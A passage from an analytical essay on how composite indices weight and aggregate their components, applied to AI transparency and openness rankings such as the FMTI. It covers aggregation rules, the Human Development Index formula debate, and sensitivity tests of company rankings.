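On the FMTI, the domain scores have standard deviations of 9.9 points for upstream, 6.2 for model and 8.8 for downstream. Companies thus differ much more in what they disclose about making a model than in what they disclose about the model itself. To turn these figures into shares of the spread, we can use an older definition of effective weight, which Paruolo and colleagues also discuss:

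$$\varepsilon_d = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(D_d, S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

Here $D_d$ is a company's points in domain $d$ and $S$ is its total. The shares add up to 1. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio because these shares can be negative and capture only linear relationships. However, the shares are easier to compare with nominal weights.

If the domains were perfectly correlated, each would contribute in proportion to its standard deviation. The three standard deviations add up to 24.9, so upstream would contribute 9.9/24.9, or about 40 per cent. If the domains were uncorrelated, each would contribute in proportion to its variance.

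| Domain | Nominal weight | Share if uncorrelated | Share if perfectly correlated | Estimated actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34% | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| Model | 30% | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| Downstream | 36% | 36% | 35% | 34% |

An exact calculation needs every company's score in each domain, because the covariances depend on which companies do well in which domains. For the model domain, we can rebuild these scores from the percentages that Wan and colleagues give for each theme. The scores range from 5 points for Midjourney and xAI to 28 for IBM, and give the domain a share of 26 per cent. For the other two domains, the published percentages cover most of the indicators, and the averages, medians and standard deviations narrow down the rest. The resulting shares are about 40 and 34 per cent. Anyone can check the shares against the team's indicator-level data.

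The actual shares are close to those for perfect correlation because the domains correlate strongly, at about 0.8 on average. IBM alone accounts for over 40 per cent of the variance in the totals, but leaving it out only lowers the model domain's share from 26 to 25 per cent. At the domain level, the FMTI's effective weights are therefore fairly close to its nominal ones, although upstream disclosures count for somewhat more than their nominal weight and disclosures about the model for somewhat less.

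### Should the two match?

Compilers who find a large gap can try to close it by changing the nominal weights. Becker and colleagues use an algorithm that searches for weights that give each component its intended influence. It works well for the Water Retention Index, whose indicators correlate only weakly. Cutting the weight of slope from 0.20 to 0.10 and raising that of groundwater to 0.29, with smaller changes elsewhere, gives all five indicators equal influence.

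For the Resource Governance Index, the algorithm needed a weight of 1.30 for reporting practices and −0.46 for safeguards, so a country would lose points for improving its safeguards. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices and the other three components got none. They suggest that the index could do without those three, because reporting practices carry much of the same information. Dropping them may be fine for predicting the ranking, but two countries with identical reporting practices and very different safeguards would then get the same score.

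Becker and colleagues themselves advise against applying such weights blindly, and see them mainly as a way to learn about an index. The Global Innovation Index uses a milder version, giving each indicator a weight of either 0.5 or 1 to balance their influence. Even this version is risky for an AI index that scores about a dozen companies, because the effective weights could change whenever a company joins or leaves. It makes more sense to keep nominal weights that the compilers can justify and publish the effective weights beside them.

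## Combining the dimensions into a score

A composite score depends on the aggregation rule the compilers choose as well as on the nominal weights. The OECD gives the example of two countries scored on four equally weighted indicators. One has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although the first does badly on three of the four indicators. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

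The two rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, so the first country's 21 offsets its low scores on the other dimensions. A rule at the other extreme uses only the lowest score.

### Five aggregation rules

Three of the common rules need only one line each. The arithmetic mean is the weighted sum introduced earlier, and the geometric mean and the minimum use the same symbols:

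$$A_c = \sum_q w_q I_{q,c} \qquad G_c = \prod_q I_{q,c}^{\,w_q} \qquad M_c = \min_q I_{q,c}$$

A threshold rule makes some components compulsory. If $R$ is the set of compulsory components and $t_q$ is the level required on each, then

$$T_c = \begin{cases} A_c & \text{if } I_{q,c} \ge t_q \text{ for every } q \in R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Pairwise ranking comes from the theory of voting, and in particular from the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. Munda, in *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries*, developed a version for composite indices with Michela Nardo. It treats each indicator as a voter who ranks the units. For units $j$ and $k$, the support for putting $j$ above $k$ is the weight of the indicators on which $j$ does better, plus half the weight of those on which they tie:

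$$e_{jk} = \sum_{q:\, I_{q,j} > I_{q,k}} w_q \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{q:\, I_{q,j} = I_{q,k}} w_q$$

The final ranking is the one with the most support, measured by summing $e_{jk}$ over every pair in which it places $j$ above $k$.

Two new invented models, again called A and B, illustrate how the rules affect an openness score on the Artificial Analysis rubric. Anyone can download A and use it without meaningful limits, but its developer has otherwise disclosed only the architecture. B is available only through an API. Its developer has published full details of the training data and much of the data itself, along with all key technical details and the training code, though not for commercial use.

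| Component | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | 3 | 2 |
| Weights: licence | 3 | 0 |
| Data: access | 0 | 2 |
| Data: licence | 0 | 3 |
| Method: disclosure | 1 | 3 |
| Method: code and its licence | 0 | 2 |
| Total (of 18) | 7 | 12 |

| Rule | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 39 | 67 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Threshold: open weights required | 39 | 0 | A |
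| Pairwise ranking | better on 2 of 6 | better on 4 of 6 | B |

Model B scores clearly higher than model A under the published formula, but A ranks higher if open weights are required. The geometric mean and the minimum give both models a score of zero, because each has a zero on at least one dimension.

Pairwise ranking agrees with the sum here, but it ignores the size of each difference. A's lead of three points on the licence for the weights counts the same as its lead of one point on access. The rule can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose that on weights, data and documentation, model P scores 3, 2 and 1, model Q scores 1, 3 and 2, and model R scores 2, 1 and 3. Q beats P on two of the three, P beats R on two, and R beats Q on two, so no order fits all three results. Computing power can also be a problem, because ten units have 3,628,800 possible rankings and the number grows very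 quickly as units are added. The OECD notes that numerical algorithms can help.

For the FMTI, pairwise ranking of companies on the 100 indicators would change nothing. If company $j$ satisfies $a$ indicators that $k$ does not, and $k$ satisfies $b$ that $j$ does not, then

$$e_{jk} = \frac{a + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - a - b)}{100} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{200}$$

and $a-b$ is just the difference between their totals. The company with the higher total therefore wins every comparison. The geometric mean and the minimum would be useless at this level, since every company fails at least one indicator and would get zero. For an index made of yes/no questions, the interesting choice is how to combine the dimensions.

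In indices with more varied data, the aggregation rule can change rankings a great deal. The OECD ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index with equal weights throughout and changed only the rule. South Korea came 5th with the arithmetic mean, 9th with pairwise ranking and 16th with the geometric mean. Belgium came 14th, 17th and 9th under the same three rules.

### Weights in a sum are exchange rates

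In a weighted sum, nominal weights set the rate at which one component can be traded for another, although people usually read them as statements of importance. If a model's score on component $q$ falls by a small amount, its score on component $r$ has to rise by $w_q/w_r$ times that amount to keep the total constant. The OECD points out that, with equal weights on the Technology Achievement Index, a country could give up 2 per cent of its patents for a 2 per cent increase in electricity consumption without affecting its score. Probably nobody who chose equal weights intended that trade-off.

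Judging importance is different from setting an exchange rate. Someone can believe that access to a model's weights matters more than documentation without believing that any amount of documentation would make up for missing weights. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) addresses this problem, and Munda (2012) reports that he and Nardo later concluded that compilers who want an index's weights to express importance have to use a non-compensatory rule. In pairwise ranking, a component's weight works like a number of votes rather than an exchange rate, because widening a lead on one component never makes up for a deficit on another.

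If we raise the combined weight on access to the model weights and the licence on them, A overtakes B at different points under the two methods. We split that weight equally between the two components and divide the rest equally among the other four. Under pairwise ranking, A overtakes B once the two components carry more than half the total weight. Under the sum, they need about 53 per cent, because B's 2 points for its API still count. The OECD advises against giving any dimension more than half the weight in a pairwise ranking, since that dimension would then decide every comparison by itself.

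Adding components together also requires what the OECD calls preference independence, which means that the trade-off between two components must not depend on the others. The OECD's counterexample is acid pollution, where several substances together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. The components of openness also interact, though less severely. Training code is far more useful to someone who also has the training data, and a permissive licence on a model's weights is useless if the public can't get them. The Artificial Analysis rubric handles the licence problem by giving closed weights a zero, but it awards the same points for training code whether or not the developer has released any data.

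These are good reasons to doubt a sum, but I think it can still be defended. Any score that lets readers compare a well-documented closed model with a badly documented open one has to assume how much good documentation makes up for a lack of openness. A compiler who uses a sum should check whether the trade-offs it implies are acceptable and report them.

### Zeros and how to repair them

A geometric mean is a compromise between a sum and a minimum. It lets high scores offset low ones, but less and less as the low ones get worse. However, a single zero makes the whole score zero, and zeros are very common in transparency data.

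Wan and colleagues publish each company's percentage score on 15 large dimensions of the 2025 FMTI. The table shows each company's unweighted average across the 15 dimensions and the number of dimensions on which it scored zero.

| Company | Average (%) | Dimensions at zero |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 93 | 0 |
| Writer | 69 | 0 |
| AI21 Labs | 64 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 52 | 2 |
| Amazon | 42 | 3 |
| Google | 40 | 3 |
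| OpenAI | 38 | 4 |
| Meta | 37 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 33 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 29 | 5 |
| Mistral | 20 | 7 |
| xAI | 17 | 9 |
| Midjourney | 16 | 9 |

A plain geometric mean gives IBM 93, Writer 66 and the other 11 companies zero. AI21 Labs would tie with xAI because it scores zero on one dimension, data properties. If it disclosed only the size of the data, its FMTI total would rise from 66 to 67, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 58, which is more than any single fact about a dataset is worth.

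The simplest repair is to add a constant to every score before multiplying. Suppose Ai2 had released OLMo 3 just as it did, but had forbidden commercial use of the training data. Its published score would fall only from 89 to 83, but its geometric mean would fall from 83 to 0, below the 61 of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2. Adding 1 to every component, which is the same as numbering the levels from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, puts this version of OLMo 3 back ahead of Nemotron, by 3.17 to 2.88. Adding 0.1 instead leaves Nemotron ahead, by 1.93 to 1.75, and the concept of openness gives no basis for choosing one constant over another.

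Country indices have needed similar fixes. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, describe an inequality-adjusted Human Development Index that uses geometric means of individual incomes and years of schooling. Its compilers added one year to everyone's schooling and replaced zero and negative incomes with a very low positive income.

Compilers can also add up the components within each dimension and use the geometric mean only across dimensions. JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides, gives the European Skills Index as an example. This works as long as no dimension scores zero, which depends on how the compilers group the components. Artificial Analysis groups its six components into two dimensions, availability (the weights) and transparency (data and method). With this grouping, A scores 29 and B scores 53, but if data and method are separate dimensions, A scores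 0 and B scores 61.

Another option is to report a range. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) give each Italian region an interval for its well-being that depends on how far the indicators may compensate for one another. An interval from the minimum to the arithmetic mean would run from 0 to 39 for A and from 0 to 67 for B. The range would show the disagreement between the two methods, but nearly every model with a zero would have an interval that starts at zero, so only the upper end would distinguish these models.

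### The Human Development Index changes its formula

The best-known argument about compensability concerns the Human Development Index. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced its arithmetic mean with a geometric one. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas side by side:

$$H_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(I_L + I_S + I_Y\right) \qquad H_{\text{new}} = I_L^{1/3} \times I_S^{1/3} \times I_Y^{1/3}$$

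where $I_L$, $I_S$ and $I_Y$ are the normalised scores for life expectancy, schooling and income.

Klugman and Kovacevic, who worked at the office that produces the index, explain the change by pointing out that the old formula gave health the same priority no matter how healthy a country already was. They think people can make up for some shortfalls but need a basic level of each dimension to benefit from the others, since education is of little use to someone who is starving. Another, more technical advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying one dimension's normalised scores by a constant does not change the ranking, whereas in an arithmetic mean it changes that dimension's relative weight.

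In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implied between income and life expectancy. He calculated how much extra income per person would make up for a one-year drop in life expectancy. The amount was 51 cents a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and increased average annual income by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's score.

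We can see where these figures come from by deriving the exchange rate. The index uses the logarithm of income, with a minimum of 163 dollars and a maximum of 108,211, and measures life expectancy from 20 to 83.2 years. For small changes, with average income $Y$ and life expectancy $L$, the income that offsets one year of life is

$$\text{arithmetic: } \; Y\,\frac{\ln(108{,}211/163)}{83.2-20} \approx 0.10\,Y \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \; Y\,\frac{\ln(Y/163)}{L-20}$$

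With the arithmetic mean and these bounds, a year of life is worth about 10 per cent of average income in every country. The geometric mean gives roughly the same value for rich countries. But Zimbabwe's income was barely above the 163-dollar minimum, so its log-scaled income score was close to zero and a year of life was worth less than 0.3 per cent of income. Ravallion calculated that switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

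Francisco Rodríguez, the office's head of research, replied that this was the purpose of the change. He argues in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that a country should care most about whatever it lacks most, so an extra dollar should count for a great deal where people can hardly afford food. He adds that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and was never meant to measure welfare or the value of a life. Income contributes very little to capabilities in rich countries, which is why the ratio between the richest and the poorest looks so extreme. He notes that the average for sub-Saharan Africa was 62.3 per cent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one.

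Ravallion was not persuaded, and in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) he asks why anyone who thinks the trade-offs are unimportant would care how much substitution the formula allows, since substitution involves trade-offs. In a later post, Ravallion (2011) adds that if growth is the overwhelming priority for Zimbabwe, the compilers should argue for that openly instead of leaving it to the formula.

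I think Ravallion has the stronger argument, at least on the main point. Rodríguez gives a good reason for making the exchange rate depend on a country's situation, but not for a rate of 51 cents, which results mostly from where the compilers set the minimum income. Small changes in the averages don't resolve the disagreement either, because an index can rank countries sensibly and still reward a terrible policy.

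Choosing a better formula is much harder. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) finds that the new HDI also values extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposes an alternative. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this alternative has more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings, and looks for an index that avoids both problems.

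### Odd trade-offs in an openness score

The same thing happens if we take a geometric mean of openness scores that include no zeros. With equal weights, the effect of a small improvement in a component is inversely proportional to that component's score. OLMo 3 scores 1 for the licence on its data and 3 for everything else, so a small improvement in that licence counts three times as much as an equal improvement in any other component.

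Suppose Ai2 withheld part of its training data, losing one point, and dropped the attribution requirement on the rest, gaining one. Its score would stay at 89 under the published formula but rise from 83 to 87 under the geometric mean. Most researchers would surely rather have all the data, even if they had to credit Ai2 for it.

With the geometric mean, you still need to think about the exchange rates between dimensions, and they are harder to see because they differ from model to model. If the objection is that B's documentation shouldn't make up for its closed weights, a threshold on open weights addresses it directly, whereas the geometric mean also penalises every other unevenness in a release, including some that hardly anyone minds.

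### Cumulative classes

The Model Openness Framework takes thresholds further and dispenses with the sum. Let $p_{\text{III}}$ be 1 if a release has every component that Class III requires, under suitable licences, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{\text{II}}$ and $p_{\text{I}}$ do the same for the components that the next two classes add. The number of classes a release has reached is then

$$p_{\text{III}} + p_{\text{III}}\,p_{\text{II}} + p_{\text{III}}\,p_{\text{II}}\,p_{\text{I}}$$

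Within each class, this is the minimum rule, because one missing component makes the product zero. The classes are ordered, and a developer gets no credit for a higher class until it has completed the lower ones. White and colleagues take this logic from open-source software, which has traditionally been either open or not. They say the classes measure how complete an open release is and should not be read as degrees of openness.

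B fails Class III because its weights are closed. A probably fails too, since Class III requires a data card and A's developer has disclosed nothing about the data. The framework would then treat both models the same as one whose developer has released nothing. That is harsh for A, although its developer could fix it by publishing the missing documents.

The fixed order is more questionable. A developer that meets Class III and also publishes all its training data, but not its testing code, stays in Class III alongside developers that have published no data. Leaving training data until last makes sense if one sees it as the final step towards full reproducibility. But a copyright holder would want the data, or at least a list of sources, long before the testing code.

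### One number, bands or a profile

All these difficulties come from combining the dimensions, which raises the question of whether compilers should combine them at all. The main argument for a single number is that it attracts attention. Greco and colleagues recount that the economist Amartya Sen, once a leading critic of combining indicators, changed his mind because of the interest and debate that the Human Development Index attracted. He called it a success that separate indicators would not have achieved. A single number is also easy to criticise. Ravallion could calculate the price of a year of life only because the compilers had committed themselves to a formula. Nobody can inspect the trade-offs that readers make when they combine 15 indicators in their heads.

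The argument against combining the dimensions is that the scores of 39 and 67 don't show that only model A is available for anyone to download. They also suggest a precision that the data may not have.

Grouping companies into bands helps avoid overstating the precision of their scores. Wan and colleagues divide their 13 companies into a top group that averages 78 points, a middle group that averages 36 and a bottom group that averages 15. This is a reasonable summary, and it keeps readers from making too much of the two-point gap between Google and Amazon. But bands based on a total score have all the trade-offs of that total, and their boundaries can be disputed. Alibaba, with 26 points, is in the middle group with Anthropic, which has 46, even though its score is closer to that of Mistral, which is in the bottom group with 18. Bands based on content, such as the MOF's classes, are better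 in this respect because a reader knows what every member of a class has released.

A profile reports each dimension separately, so it needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of companies unranked. On the 15 FMTI dimensions, we can rank one company above another without weights only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. That is true of 23 of the 78 pairs, and IBM is the higher company in ten of them. IBM can't be ranked above Anthropic or Writer this way, because Anthropic has a higher percentage on its acceptable use policy and Writer has a higher percentage on usage data. For the other 55 pairs, any ranking depends on a judgement about which dimensions matter more.

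That seems a strong reason to publish a profile, but not a very strong one to withhold the total. Artificial Analysis provides for both in its specification. It promises to publish the component scores and suggests a chart with one axis for using a model and another for replicating it. On these axes, A would score 100 for use and 8 for replication, and B would score 33 and 83. The chart takes a few seconds longer to read than a ranking, but it shows nearly everything about how the two models differ.

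Readers with a specific purpose can then apply their own thresholds. A hospital that must run a model on its own servers would first exclude every model without downloadable weights, then compare the rest on its other criteria. The first step would exclude B, despite its score of 67. A researcher studying how training data affects a model's behaviour would start with the data components and exclude A.

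## Testing how far the ranking depends on the choices made

The compilers of an index choose its indicators, weights and aggregation rule, and other competent people might have chosen differently at each step. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the index under many defensible choices to see how much the scores and ranks move. Sensitivity analysis identifies which of those choices cause the movement. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed using both while an index is being built, partly to judge how reliable its ranks are. The OECD handbook contains a full example.

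### Recomputing the index many times

The procedure is simple, though it takes a computer:

1. List the choices that a reasonable compiler could have made differently, with the options for each.
2. Give each option a probability.
3. Draw one option for every choice at random, and rank all the units with that combination.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. For each unit, report the median rank and a rank interval, such as the range that contains 90 per cent of its ranks.

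In the handbook, the OECD tests the Technology Achievement Index this way on 23 countries. Each run uses one of three ways to treat the raw data (min-max, z-scores or no normalisation), one of three aggregation rules (arithmetic mean, geometric mean or pairwise ranking), one of three weighting methods, and one of 20 experts to supply the weights. It also leaves out one of the eight indicators, or none. To summarise how far a run departs from the original ranking, the OECD uses the average shift in rank,

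$$R_S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\left|\text{Rank}_{\text{ref}}(c) - \text{Rank}(c)\right|$$

where $M$ is the number of units and $\text{Rank}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original rank.

Countries' ranks shifted by almost three places on average, and the shift reached nine in some runs with pairwise ranking. The leading countries remained clearly separated from the weakest, but those in between changed rank a lot. The OECD concludes that if these options reflect real disagreement among experts, the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

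A rank interval depends on which options are tested and on the probability given to each. In the OECD's test, leaving out any given one of the eight indicators was as likely as leaving out none, so eight runs in nine dropped an indicator. Someone who trusted the list of indicators would have dropped one far less often and found narrower intervals. Compilers can also make a ranking look robust by testing only small changes, or unreliable by including options nobody would defend. They should publish the list of options along with the intervals.

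To test its ranking, the FMTI team could vary whether indicators or dimensions get equal weight, and whether a company earns a point for naming a supplier that holds the missing information. Artificial Analysis could vary the spacing between its levels. Either could also flip a few scores at random in each run to simulate scoring errors.

### Which choice moves the ranks

Let $Y$ be the result of interest, such as one company's rank or the average shift, let $X_i$ be one of the choices, and let $X_{\sim i}$ be all the others. There are two standard measures of how much $X_i$ matters:

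$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The first-order effect, $S_i$, is the share of the variance that would disappear on average if the compilers fixed $X_i$ and left everything else open. It is the same correlation ratio used for effective weights, but calculated for a choice instead of an indicator. The total effect, $S_{Ti}$, is the share that would remain on average if they fixed everything except $X_i$. The total effect is larger than the first-order effect when the choice interacts with others.

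The OECD ran the test twice. The second run used 72 countries and fixed the arithmetic mean as the aggregation rule. The table shows the effects on the average shift in rank.

| Choice | First-order, rule open | Total, rule open | First-order, rule fixed | Total, rule fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 | – | – |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
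| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Missing data | – | – | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In the first test, the first-order effects add up to 0.5, so half of the variance comes from interactions. An analyst who changed one choice at a time would have missed these interactions and might have dismissed the weighting method, which has a first-order effect of 0.04 but a total effect of 0.33. Some of the interaction comes from the test's design. For example, the choice of expert makes no difference in runs that use the "benefit of the doubt" method, which needs no experts.

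To reduce the uncertainty, compilers should first settle the choice with the largest first-order effect, which here is the aggregation rule. They can safely ignore a choice only if its total effect is close to zero, as it is for normalisation and missing data. In one case, the method for filling gaps gave Malaysia an unrealistic 234 patents per million people, but this hardly affected its rank. The ranking became much more robust once the aggregation rule was fixed, and the OECD recommends that developers agree on this rule before anything else.

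The Joint Research Centre, the OECD's partner on the handbook, also audits indices for the organisations that publish them. Its auditors check whether the indicators in each dimension fit together statistically, then vary choices such as the weights and the aggregation rule to see how far the ranks move. Varying the choices would be very useful for the FMTI, but the statistical check would be less so, because the FMTI is a formative index and covers only 13 companies.

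### Intervals from disagreement among indicators

Another way to get rank intervals is to treat the indicators themselves as uncertain. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, did this for the Human Development Index, Doing Business (the World Bank's index of business regulation) and Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties. They assume that each country has a hidden level of performance and that every indicator is a noisy signal of it. If the countries rank in the same order on every indicator, the ranking is certain. The more the orders differ, the wider the intervals.

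The intervals were very wide. The World Bank had praised Georgia, Saudi Arabia and Mauritius for climbing to 18th, 23rd and 27th on Doing Business, but Høyland and colleagues estimated 95 per cent intervals of 14th to 60th for Georgia, 18th to 74th for Saudi Arabia and 21st to 86th for Mauritius. More than 100 countries in the middle of the ranking were almost impossible to tell apart. On the Human Development Index, 31 countries had at least a 5 per cent chance of belonging in the top ten, and none had more than a 75 per cent chance. Freedom House's ranking was less uncertain, with 17 plausible candidates for the top ten.

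Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2012) reach the same conclusion in the journal version and call ranking every adjacent country "a rather courageous activity". According to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, the research led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty.

However, the method makes sense only for a reflective index. Høyland and colleagues say in a footnote that they regard all three of their indices as reflective, which is debatable for the Human Development Index and would be clearly wrong for the FMTI. The method would treat the difference between AI21 Labs' scores on acquiring data and on the data's properties as noise, but that difference reflects what the company disclosed. For a formative index, I think it is better to vary the compilers' choices and keep the indicators as they are.

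### Recalculating the FMTI

Wan and colleagues' table of 15 dimensions is enough for a simple version of this test. It leaves out four small dimensions with 11 indicators in total: data processing, methods, accountability, and "other resources", which covers the model's cost and the organisation chart. In some text versions of the table, the usage-data row is labelled "0" and the impact row is labelled "Usage Data". Anyone who copies the table should therefore check the row labels against the averages in the paper's text, which are 25 per cent for usage data and 29 per cent for impact.

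We can work out how much the four missing dimensions add to each company's score. Google has 35 points on the 89 indicators in the table and 41 in total, so it earned six on the other 11. It disclosed neither its costs nor its organisation chart, so all six points come from the three missing dimensions that have three indicators each, and each point is worth a third of a dimension. We can do the same for every company, because the paper names the few that disclosed their costs or organisation chart.

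The table gives each company's score in four versions of the index, with its rank in brackets. The three upstream dimensions in the last column are data acquisition, data properties and computing power.

| Company | Published total | Average of all 19 dimensions | Average of the 15 in the table | Three upstream dimensions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 (1) | 95 (1) | 93 (1) | 100 (1) |
| Writer | 72 (2) | 71 (2) | 69 (2) | 66 (2) |
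| AI21 Labs | 66 (3) | 66 (3) | 64 (3) | 38 (3) |
| Anthropic | 46 (4) | 47 (4) | 52 (4) | 8 (9) |
| Google | 41 (5) | 42 (5) | 40 (6) | 15 (7) |
| Amazon | 39 (6) | 40 (6) | 42 (5) | 9 (8) |
| OpenAI | 35 (7) | 36 (7) | 38 (7) | 3 (11) |
| DeepSeek | 32 (8) | 35 (8) | 33 (9) | 27 (4) |
| Meta | 31 (9) | 29 (9) | 37 (8) | 25 (5) |
| Alibaba | 26 (10) | 28 (10) | 29 (10) | 16 (6) |
| Mistral | 18 (11) | 18 (11) | 20 (11) | 0 (12=) |
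| xAI | 14 (12=) | 14 (12) | 17 (12) | 4 (10) |
| Midjourney | 14 (12=) | 12 (13) | 16 (13) | 0 (12=) |

Averaging the 15 published dimensions swaps Google with Amazon and DeepSeek with Meta, while the top four stay in place. The swaps depend on leaving out the four small dimensions, on which Google earned two more points than Amazon, and DeepSeek earned five while Meta earned none. Giving equal weight to dimensions instead of indicators is not enough to cause the swaps, because averaging all 19 dimensions keeps the published order, except that it breaks the tie between xAI and Midjourney.

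The comparison between Google and Amazon is also a good small example of sensitivity analysis because it involves two choices, each with two options. The table shows Google's lead in percentage points.

| | All dimensions | Without the four small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per indicator | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Equal weight per dimension | +1.3 | −2.8 |

The four values have a variance of 3.34. The column averages are 1.66 and −1.38, and the variance between them is 2.32, so the first-order effect of leaving out the small dimensions is 2.32/3.34, or 0.70. The row averages are 1.00 and −0.72, so the first-order effect of the weighting is 0.22. The remaining 0.08 is the interaction, which raises the total effects to 0.78 for leaving out the small dimensions and 0.30 for the weighting. Which dimensions are included matters about three times as much here as how they are weighted.

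Both choices matter little for the ranking as a whole. If tied companies share the average of their places, the average shift between the published ranking and the 15-dimension ranking is 0.4 places. But for the version with three upstream dimensions, the average shift is 2.2 places, which is a lot among 13 companies. Anthropic falls from 4th to 9th and OpenAI from 7th to 11th, while DeepSeek rises from 8th to 4th.

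### How much weight it takes to change places

An index that counts only upstream disclosures is an extreme case, so it helps to ask how much weight those disclosures would need before two companies changed places. Let the three upstream dimensions share a weight of $w$ equally, and let the other 12 dimensions in the published table share the rest. If $U$ is a company's average on the upstream dimensions and $R$ its average on the others, its score is $wU + (1-w)R$. For company $j$, which leads on the others, and company $k$, which leads upstream, the scores are equal when

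$$w^{*} = \frac{R_j - R_k}{(R_j - R_k) + (U_k - U_j)}$$

Anthropic averages 8.3 on the upstream dimensions and 63.4 on the others, while DeepSeek averages 27.0 and 34.4. The break-even weight is therefore

$$w^{*} = \frac{63.4 - 34.4}{(63.4 - 34.4) + (27.0 - 8.3)} = \frac{29.0}{47.7} \approx 0.61$$

DeepSeek passes Anthropic only if the three dimensions carry more than about 61 per cent of the weight, compared with 20 per cent in a plain average of the 15 dimensions. Each of the three would then have to count about six times as much as each of the other 12. Someone who studies how companies train models might accept that weighting, but few others would.

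The other break-even weights vary widely. DeepSeek passes OpenAI once the upstream dimensions carry about 35 per cent of the weight. Google needs about 47 per cent to regain its lead over Amazon, but it needs that much only because the table leaves out the dimensions on which Google did better. AI21 Labs passes Writer if the upstream dimensions carry less than about 2 per cent, because the two companies are almost level on the other 12. No value of $w$ would put Anthropic above AI21 Labs, which leads on both groups of dimensions.

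When all 19 dimensions are included, DeepSeek passes Anthropic only if the six upstream dimensions carry enough of the total weight. That threshold is between 48 and 57 per cent, depending on which dimensions contain DeepSeek's five unlisted points. In a plain average, the six carry 32 per cent. Anthropic's lead is therefore a bit less secure than it appears in the published table, but reversing it would still take a strong preference for upstream disclosures.

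### When no weighting can reverse the order

Some comparisons, including those between some pairs of FMTI profiles, don't depend on the weights because one company dominates the other. On single indicators, this means that it satisfies every indicator the other does and at least one more.

OLMo 3 dominates NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 on the Artificial Analysis rubric, scoring at least as high on all six components and higher on three. Changing the spacing between score levels couldn't reverse their order, because dominance depends only on which model has the higher level on each component.

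To test for dominance on the FMTI, we need to know how many indicators the lower-scoring company satisfies that the higher-scoring one doesn't. Wan and colleagues publish the share of indicators, $m$, on which each pair of companies has the same result. Let $a$ be the number that only the higher scorer satisfies and $b$ the number that only the lower scorer satisfies. Then $a + b = 100(1-m)$, and $a - b$ is the gap between their totals, so

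$$b = \frac{100(1-m) - \text{gap}}{2}$$

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same result on 85 per cent of the indicators, and Anthropic's total is 11 points higher. This gives $b = (15 - 11)/2 = 2$ and $a = 13$, so Anthropic comes close to dominating OpenAI. OpenAI does better only on the bug bounty and the policy on keeping and deleting users' data. It describes its deletion policy well enough to get the point, while Anthropic does not make clear how a deletion request affects the training data for current and future models.

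OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators together outweighed the 13 that only Anthropic satisfies. If the 13 have equal weight, the two would have to average more than 6.5 times that weight. The ratio $a/b$ is therefore a simple measure of how secure a lead is.

| Comparison | Only the higher scorer satisfies | Only the lower scorer satisfies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 13 | 2 | 6.5 |
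| AI21 Labs over Anthropic | 28 | 8 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek over Alibaba | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Alibaba over Mistral | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic over DeepSeek | 31 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic over Google | 14 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Writer over AI21 Labs | 23 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Google over Amazon | 10 | 8 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI over DeepSeek | 25 | 22 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek over Meta | 15 | 14 | 1.1 |

A larger lead can be easier to reverse. Anthropic leads DeepSeek by 14 points and OpenAI by only 11, but its lead over OpenAI is much harder to reverse because Anthropic and OpenAI disclose similar things, while DeepSeek discloses very different ones.

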